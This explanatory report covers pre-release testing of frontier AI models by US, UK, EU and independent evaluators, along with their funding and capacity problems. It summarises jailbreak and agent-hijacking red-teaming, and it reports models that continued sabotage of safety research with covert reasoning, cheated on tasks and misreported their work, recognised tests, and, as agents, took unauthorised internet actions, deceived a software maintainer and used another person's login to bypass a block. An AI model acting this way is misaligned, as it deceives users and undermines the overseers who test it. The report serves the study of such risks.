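# Pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI: how programmes fail through missing capacity, late timing and political cuts, and what guards against each

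## What is pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI, and who carries it out?

Pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI means testing a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it to the public. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models. Since 2023 governments have tested them too, chiefly in the United States and the United Kingdom, and a few private research groups do similar work. Most of this outside testing depends on voluntary agreements with the developers.

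A testing programme can fail because it lacks the staff, computing power or expertise to do the work. It can also fail because it tests models after their release, or because a government narrows its scope or withdraws its funding while evaluations are under way.

Evaluators run two broad kinds of test. One, the capability test, measures what a model can do. For hacking, a common format is the "capture the flag" challenge. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, give the model software tools and see whether it can break in and find the flag. Scoring is automatic because the model either returns the flag or does not. Other fields need other formats. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemistry tests made in partnership with the US government's testing center to help agencies judge the risks models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's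 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

A safeguard test measures how well a developer's safeguards would stop a released model from using those capabilities to help with harmful tasks. Safeguards include trained refusals and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. In a simple test, an expert takes the model as the public would receive it, asks for help with the steps of a particular crime, and rewords the request after each refusal to see whether the model complies. Evaluators need the results of both capability and safeguard tests because weak safeguards matter far more on a model that can plan a serious cyberattack than on one with no dangerous capabilities.

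The stakes are highest when a model opens a new capability tier, meaning that its abilities, for example in hacking or biology, clearly exceed those of earlier models. Results from earlier models are then a poor guide to the new one.

### The steps of an evaluation

The fullest public description of the process comes from the British government's evaluator, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It dates from the institute's first year, so the details have probably changed, but the work is still done in the same order.

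An evaluator first needs to know that a model is coming, and roughly when, in order to prepare. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute's staff design, review and approve their experiments before they receive the model, and even draft the report with the findings left blank, because release is often imminent by the time testing starts. They choose models that they expect to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and they acknowledge that this method could miss a dangerous model.

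UK AISI then asks the developer for access to two versions of the model, the one the public will get and a "helpful only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further on chosen tasks. It wants the developer's own test results for comparison, and a guarantee that the developer will not log the institute's tests, because logs would expose its methods.

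The access window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the model's release, and late access shortens it. UK AISI divided its testing into tiers. Light, automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. If they turn up something worrying, standard tests with some manual work take another one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, with full teams of experts and sometimes trials on human volunteers, take several weeks more. A developer that gives access five days before launch therefore leaves too little time to finish even the lightest tier. The institute considered testing an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one, but it had not settled how close the resemblance must be.

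Evaluators sometimes get access to a model only after its release. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, in September 2026. Anthropic had proposed access in late May, and the two sides negotiated for months over its type and scope. By the time ENISA had the model, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not test.

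Once evaluators have access to the model, they try to draw out the most it can do, a process called elicitation, so that a low score reflects the model's limits and not a weak test. They use different prompts, connect the model to software tools, give it extra training, and break or remove its safeguards. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that when UK AISI ran cyber tests in July 2026, it gave models internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers to measure maximum capability. Results obtained this way do not show what an ordinary customer would encounter.

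Elicitation can also inflate a score. If testers tune their prompts on the tasks they later use for the test, the model will look better than it is, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and testing. Underestimation is harder to rule out. The institute's staff wrote that they had "a long way to go" before they could say they were getting close to the best performance a determined user might get from a model.

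A shortage of capacity shows most at this step. Automated tests need little labour, but UK AISI attached low accuracy and low confidence to its light tier and advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated results alone. Expert testing takes so much labour that the institute usually ran each scenario only once. An understaffed evaluator can still produce a score, and readers may take a low score as reassuring when it only reflects a lack of thorough testing.

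The evaluator then writes a report comparing the scores with baselines, which are the results of human experts, novices or earlier models on the same tasks, and sends the findings to the developer, ideally before release. The public usually learns of the findings, if at all, through the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. UK AISI's staff did not regard their reports as certificates, because they judged the science too immature to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

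In the United States and Britain, the developer normally decides what to do about the results. It may release the model as planned, delay it, restrict it to a small group of vetted users or repair it first. A repair might mean retraining the model to refuse a certain kind of request, or adding a classifier that catches an attack the testers found. The evaluator should test again after a repair, since otherwise nobody outside the company knows whether it worked. New tests also make sense after release whenever the developer adds a substantial feature, such as web search or a way for customers to retrain the model.

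Political cuts can break this sequence at any point. A government can keep a programme open but scope it down, which means narrowing what it may test, publish or decide. A whole category of risk may then be excluded before testing begins. A mid-cycle cut is a loss of money, staff or remit while evaluations are under way. If it comes between the report and the retest, the evaluator has found a weakness but no longer has the means to check the repair.

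### The US center

The American evaluator began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as memoranda that are not legally binding.

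In June 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave more weight to the potential of commercial AI, but kept safety and vulnerability evaluation in its remit, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In autumn 2026 the center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

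The programme grew between the two renamings. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in a notice that the government later took down. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements continued under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. This brought the number of participating companies to five.

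Under the 2026 agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center may evaluate models before they are publicly available and assess them again afterwards. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so evaluators can probe the models' capabilities more thoroughly. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can work with secret information about weapons or attack methods. Experts from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of these took place before release, so it is unclear how often the center tested a model in time to affect its launch.

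Developers are not required to give the center access to their models or to follow its advice. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its arrangements with developers as voluntary and gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its feedback is meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", according to the May announcement. Executive Order 14409, which added a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities in June 2026, also relies on voluntary participation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

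The federal government funds the center, and two kinds of congressional action matter to its survival: authorization, which creates a programme in law and may cap its spending, and appropriation, which supplies the money, usually year by year. As of May 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would have given the center a permanent legal footing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then, a new administration had changed the center's name and priorities without a vote in Congress.

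### UK AISI

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and set out its plan for the institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is publicly funded, according to its *About* page.

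Britain's institute has had unusually good access to models, given that the country has no major AI developer of its own. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States could match this. In the same interview, published in CNA's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*, he left open the possibility of legislation if voluntary testing stops being enough.

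The weakness of the arrangement showed within weeks. In September the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days, and in October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute had no legal remedy because it cannot compel a company to share a model. A foreign government could therefore interrupt its work with a request to companies across the Atlantic. Narayan conceded this in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

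A developer also does not have to act on what UK AISI finds. Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is "not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union, by contrast, has given its evaluator legal powers. The EU AI Office is a publicly funded part of the European Commission, the Union's executive. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's obligations on providers of general-purpose models. The central provision, set out on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the office to evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks",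 the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The office may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

Under the Act, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can also order a developer to reduce a risk it finds and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

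These powers do not create a system of testing before release. Article 92 does not require developers to submit each new model for examination. It allows an evaluation only when there is a gap in the documents or a suspected risk, and the office must first consult a board of member states. The European evaluator has the strongest right of access of the three, but no routine occasion to use it before a launch.

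### Independent evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best-known private evaluator. Donations provide most of its funding. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and in September 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

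Apollo Research, a group known for studying whether models deceive their overseers, announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its charitable sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build products for monitoring AI agents. As a company, Apollo can grow with its sales, but some of its potential customers are the developers whose models it examines.

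Neither group has a legal right to see a model or to have its findings acted on. Each depends on a developer's invitation, which also determines how much of the development process the group sees. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing only the finished model comes too late for some dangers. It cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees.

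## What has testing before release found, and what has it changed?

Government testers have changed AI products mainly by breaking their safeguards. They report how they got a model to give forbidden help, and the developer fixes the weakness. Tests of what a model can do have led to fewer changes, because developers had usually measured the same abilities themselves. Some of the most worrying findings concern how models behave when they work unsupervised, and developers published several of these as warnings while going ahead with the release.

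### Flaws that developers fixed

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of flaws that the American and British evaluators had found in their systems. The evaluators' own statements were short. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the US center's research with "concrete security improvements" at both companies, but gives no figures and refers readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work benefited from in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The published details of the flaws therefore come from the companies, which chose what to disclose.

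In the American case, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. This access helped the team understand the system's design, and they later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

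This is the best-documented fix to come from the American center. Early access prepared the team for the work, but the team found the flaws after customers had started using the product, so the fix is not a success for testing before release.

In May 2025, before the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, UK AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, attacking them to find weaknesses. The work continued through both launches. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that would have banned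 the testers' accounts.

The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testing started again. OpenAI counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led it to change the product's engineering, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. One group of flaws let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation.

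UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of rapid testing, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. Some flaws would also have been much harder to find without the institute's inside access, so ordinary users posed less danger than the number of reports suggests.

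Anthropic describes similar work on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of that account, both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers and got past them with ciphers, universal jailbreaks and automated searches for better attacks. Anthropic responded by changing the classifiers' architecture and improving particular filters.

By 2026 UK AISI had shifted its focus to hacking, and its testers were still bypassing safeguards quickly. The Decoder reports that they took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked, so no outsider confirmed the fix.

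OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, on July 9, 2026. Before the launch, UK AISI attacked the models' safeguards and OpenAI repaired them over several rounds. The institute could again read the monitoring program's reasoning and see its decisions as they happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, without appearing to reduce its skill. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

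UK AISI broke through OpenAI's safeguards in every round, even though the company had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak from that search succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after further repairs. Four private testing organizations had also worked on the safeguards for more than a month, with a similar view of the monitoring program. The published accounts do not show how far UK AISI's discoveries overlapped with theirs, and OpenAI might have found these weaknesses without a government's help. But the accounts suggest that the institute was not repeating work the company had already finished.

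Testers ran out of time with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with classifiers that block dangerous work in fields such as hacking and biology, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic gave UK AISI the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that within a few hours the testers had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

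The institute described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window", and it was still testing the model when it came out. The testers already had the launch version, so any repair had to wait until after the launch. Anthropic said it would keep improving the safeguards and working with the institute.

On their own, two of Anthropic's other tests would have made its safeguards look stronger than they were. The first was a public competition against similar safeguards on an older Claude model, which drew about 100,000 attempts and, by the company's estimate, around 1,000 hours of effort. It produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on single tasks. The competitors could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it, so they had a harder job than the British team. In the second test, an outside partner tried 30 publicly known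 jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests about hacking. A private firm, Trajectory Labs, did get some single answers from the older model in about five days.

### Findings that developers already knew or only recorded

Most of UK AISI's cyber capability results agree with what the companies had already measured. The institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break through step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In UK AISI's early-access tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, completed this range in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Sol scored 95 percent on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 85 percent, although the margins of error overlap. OpenAI had measured 96.7 percent for Sol on its own set of such tasks and was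 already treating the model as highly capable at hacking.

Anthropic also knew that Mythos 5 was very capable at hacking. To explain its extra safeguards, it cited its own evaluations, in which Mythos 5 matched or beat Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, for example, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 70.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

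UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and saw no such advance. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. On Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 never succeeded. No model had yet completed a third range, Doing Life, which adds basic defences such as antivirus software. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, but Mythos Preview got slightly further on average. The institute concluded that Mythos 5, like Mythos Preview, could attack a small, poorly secured company network once it was inside.

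Independent confirmation is useful even when it changes nothing at launch. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 on the same simulated network, which let governments see that two rival companies had reached roughly the same level within a month of each other. Neither company could easily have shown this alone, since each normally lacks access to the other's unreleased models.

UK AISI also tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant inside an AI company. It never did so when given ordinary work. The testers then wrote the opening steps of a task, including acts of sabotage, and presented them to the model as its own. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for Mythos Preview and 1 percent for two other recent Claude models. In 69 percent of those cases where the testers' opening included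 written reasoning, the model's reasoning did not match its visible output, which UK AISI counted as covert behaviour. The figure for Mythos Preview was almost the same.

Anthropic published the result in full but did not consider it actively dangerous, because the model was continuing misconduct it had not started and earlier models had given similar results in such tests. UK AISI was unsure what the finding meant for real use but called it noteworthy. A model might drift into misconduct in some other way, such as by misunderstanding what its user wants, and a tendency to continue would then make things worse.

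Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, thought Anthropic had played the finding down. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written while both models were shut down under a US government order, criticises the company for reporting such regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They are right about the emphasis, since Anthropic's executive summary leaves the result out. But Simula's own summary says that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely to compromise safety research, without mentioning that the testers had started the sabotage in every one of those cases.

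UK AISI tested how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves when it has a reason to cheat by giving it machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores. The model often cheated, then played this down or left it out when it summarized its work for the user, even though its private reasoning described the same strategies as cheating. The institute also found that automated monitors caught unwanted actions much more reliably when they could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI published the finding with a warning that the released model may sometimes mislead users about what it has done, which helps customers supervise the model but does not change how it behaves.

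### The 122-run study of July 2026

UK AISI's most striking result came from models that had already been released. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, a difference too small to explain the gap.

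Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its human maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

UK AISI attached several caveats to these numbers:

- The setup, with internet access on and the developers' classifiers off, did not match any product on sale.
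- In some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible unless it went beyond its limits. In others the agent had correct instructions and misbehaved anyway.
- The instructions did not specifically forbid deceiving people or using the internet for anything but the task, although OpenAI points out that they did name several systems as off limits.
- The institute cannot say how common such behaviour would be elsewhere, or whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

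The agents did not break out of the institute's secure test environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes.

Anthropic had some warning of this tendency. In June it had reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. In one of its own tests, the model used another employee's login to get around a security block, after its reasoning had described this as "ethically questionable". The British tests added evidence of how far the behaviour could go. UK AISI had not expected such extensive and severe deception either, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

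Both sides then made changes. UK AISI is restricting internet access and adding live monitoring to its tests. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The company later reported that its next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. It cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI could not check the improvement before launch because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from it.

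### How much a clean result proves

Sceptics doubt that good test results are strong evidence of a model's safety. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the tests in that model's system card "pretty thin" and had little confidence that they would reveal a new dangerous ability or a new kind of misbehaviour.

Weak elicitation can hide an ability, and UK AISI acknowledged that Mythos 5 would probably have done better on the institute's cyber ranges if it had been allowed to generate more text. Tests of behaviour can miss even more, since a model may act well in one setting and badly in another. In June the institute reported that Mythos 5 never sabotaged safety research of its own accord. Less than two months later, an agent running on the same model deceived a stranger on the internet. The two results are consistent because the June tests covered only research sabotage, as UK AISI said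 at the time, and did not show that the model would behave well in general.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. UK AISI tested whether Mythos 5 could tell a record of real use from an artificial copy when shown both. It was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and between 60 and 78 percent for earlier Claude models.

Evaluators have tried to make their tests more realistic. With the institute's new methods, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test while doing ordinary research work, and did so only 1.3 percent of the time when continuing sabotage that testers had begun. The methods barely changed how well it could spot a test when asked directly. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. That could mean the newer model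 notices tests less often, or that it notices them without writing it down.

UK AISI concedes much of this. Its testers wrote that they could not be confident that good behaviour in their evaluations represents behaviour in real use. They justify testing by the problems it does find, which developers can then address before more capable models come out. A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, whether or not the model suspects a test, while a failed attack may only mean that the attacker ran out of time. Similarly, a model that breaks into a network in 7 out of 10 attempts has the skill to do so, although a model that fails might be hiding its ability.

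Testing before release is justified, but a clean result does not guarantee safety, and summaries tend to leave out a test's limits. METR, for example, tested whether a pre-release version of Mythos 5 could automate AI research. It ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from the developer. In its executive summary, Anthropic reported only that METR's testing was consistent with the company's own conclusion.

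## What happens when no one has the capacity to evaluate a new model?

When no outside evaluator can test a new model, the developer usually releases it anyway, and the public has only the developer's own tests to rely on. Testing is voluntary in the United States and Britain, so a shortage of staff at the evaluator means less outside testing, or none, rather than a delayed launch.

Evaluators often lack only some of what they need, as when METR ran out of hard enough tasks for Mythos 5. Each missing resource weakens the results in a different way.

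### What an evaluator needs

Skilled people are probably the scarcest input to an evaluation. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at UK AISI trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Someone who knows the biology then has to judge whether such a recipe would work. Without that person, an evaluator can count how often a model complies but cannot tell whether its answers are accurate enough to be dangerous.

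NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives an idea of the mix of skills the US center, CAISI, wants to hire. It asks for 34 new posts, including 14 for AI researchers, research engineers and evaluation scientists, and two for senior specialists in offensive hacking. Two more are for physical scientists, but none has the title of biologist or chemist, although the money is meant to cover testing for chemical and biological threats. The center can borrow experts from other agencies, but its timetable then depends on those agencies' schedules.

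Testers also need computing power, both for automated attacks like the one on the chatbot and to let a model work for a long time on a hard task. If they have to ration it, the model's scores come out too low. An evaluator needs less computing power of its own if it runs the model on the developer's servers, but it then depends on the developer for computing power as well as the model.

An evaluator needs classified premises and networks to use secret knowledge of weapons in its tests. It also needs protection from thieves, who may target it if it holds an unreleased model or a list of the model's weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the risk of theft in relation to Executive Order 14409, which could concentrate sensitive details of models in federal computer systems.

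Tests have to be hard enough for the newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol came so close to full marks on UK AISI's expert-level hacking challenges that a better model could hardly score higher. An evaluator whose tests are all this easy can tell that a model is at least as good as an expert, but not how much better it is or whether it has reached a new capability tier. Harder tests have to be ready before the model arrives, so specialists also have to spend time on them between evaluations.

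The last input is the developer's help, which money cannot buy. Unless the developer provides a version of the model without trained refusals, testers spend much of the access window breaking safeguards, and a low capability score may only mean that the model refused the tasks. Even UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models, according to The New York Times. This makes it harder for them to rule out that a model was trained on some of the test material, which would inflate its score. If a developer gives an evaluator no access, the evaluator can only test the public version after launch, as any customer could.

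### American and British money and staff

Published comparisons of the American and British programmes give different funding figures. An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million for 2026, and reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Official budgets show that both comparisons are about right but count different funding.

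Congress provided "up to $10,000,000" for the center in fiscal year 2026, out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The center also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The other $5 million comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) records a $10 million award to help the institute grow. The think tank IFP describes this as a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or $5 million a year if the center divided it evenly. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so $10 million was also the more current figure by November, when the Associated Press published its figure.

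The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) budgeted £66 million for UK AISI for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the following four years. At about $1.33 to the pound, the rate behind The New York Times's conversions, these sums are $88 million and $80 million. Using these dollar amounts gives the two published ratios.

| Comparison | US center | UK AISI | Ratio |
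|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | $10 million (yearly appropriation) | $80 million (2026/27) | 8 to 1 |
| Transformer | $15 million (appropriation and half the loan) | $88 million (2025/26) | 5.9 to 1 |

Neither outlet explains its calculation, but the match is close. A third comparison, in the New York Times, is misleading. It sets £360 million of British government money (about $480 million) beside the $10 million that the US center would get in 2026. UK AISI's annual budget shows that the £360 million must cover several years, so the implied ratio of 48 to 1 overstates the annual gap.

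British funding is larger, but it is not growing. DSIT describes the £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations until 2030. The sum does not rise with inflation, so it will pay for a little less testing each year, while developers release more capable models that take more work to test. DSIT also calls its figures a guide. In July 2026, Computer Weekly reported, a minister said the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so the budget may change.

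The US administration, through NIST, has proposed raising the center's budget from $11 million to $27 million in fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update*, a later presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives $28 million for what appears to be the same request. The budget tables suggest that the figures differ because the first document measures the increase after an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million, and the second measures it before.

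About a third of the increase would go to pay and benefits, and much of the rest to research contracts, other outside services and equipment. NIST planned to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the money and four without it, so it expected funding to limit its output. Published reports are only part of the center's work, however, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

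Even $27 million would be about a third of the British budget and well below estimates of the cost of a full programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger American center with its own high-security computing and specialists. It estimates the cost at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. UK AISI's budget falls within that annual range, while the existing US center's $10 million to $15 million is less than a quarter of the low end.

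Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to give the center a basis in law, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center would need close to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he had earlier withdrawn an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. These estimates come from people who want a bigger center, and the Federation's range is wide, so they are more a rough guide to scale than a precise requirement.

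The staff gap is harder to measure. UK AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff by July, when DSIT (2026) published its annual report. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times the US center's staff. If so, the center probably has around 30 people, and the 34 posts that NIST requested would roughly double it. The center's team is well regarded and has included Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions.

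Both programmes compete with companies that pay far more. UK AISI can pay most of its staff up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and some of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. In its request, NIST budgets salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for the scientific and technical posts. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector.

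A comparison of these two budgets leaves out some American capacity. Executive Order 14409 assigns the design of classified cyber tests to other bodies, including the National Security Agency, whose resources for this are not public. But the order relies on existing appropriations rather than new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for such technical work. The British budget also pays for research beyond testing new models, such as a UK AISI study of how far chatbots can change people's political opinions.

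The difference in size seems to affect results. Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The American testers may have reported flaws privately or in classified form, so the cards do not prove that they found nothing. But outsiders can see far more of what the British testers contributed.

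### Why a team that is usually busy falls behind

An evaluator may seem to have enough staff and still deliver most of its results late. An example from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why.

Suppose that a team tests one model at a time, that each evaluation takes three weeks on average, and that a new model arrives every four weeks on average. Both figures are plausible. UK AISI's light and standard tiers together took two to four weeks, and it tested more than 30 models in roughly its first two and a half years, which is close to one every four weeks. The team is busy 75 percent of the time, so its manager might reasonably think it has a quarter of its time to spare.

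The example needs a few more assumptions:

- Models arrive at random and independently of one another, so two may come in the same week and none for the next two months.
- The length of an evaluation also varies at random (it follows an exponential distribution), so many are short and a few are very long.
- The team takes models in order of arrival and never abandons one.
- The process has run long enough for the averages to settle.

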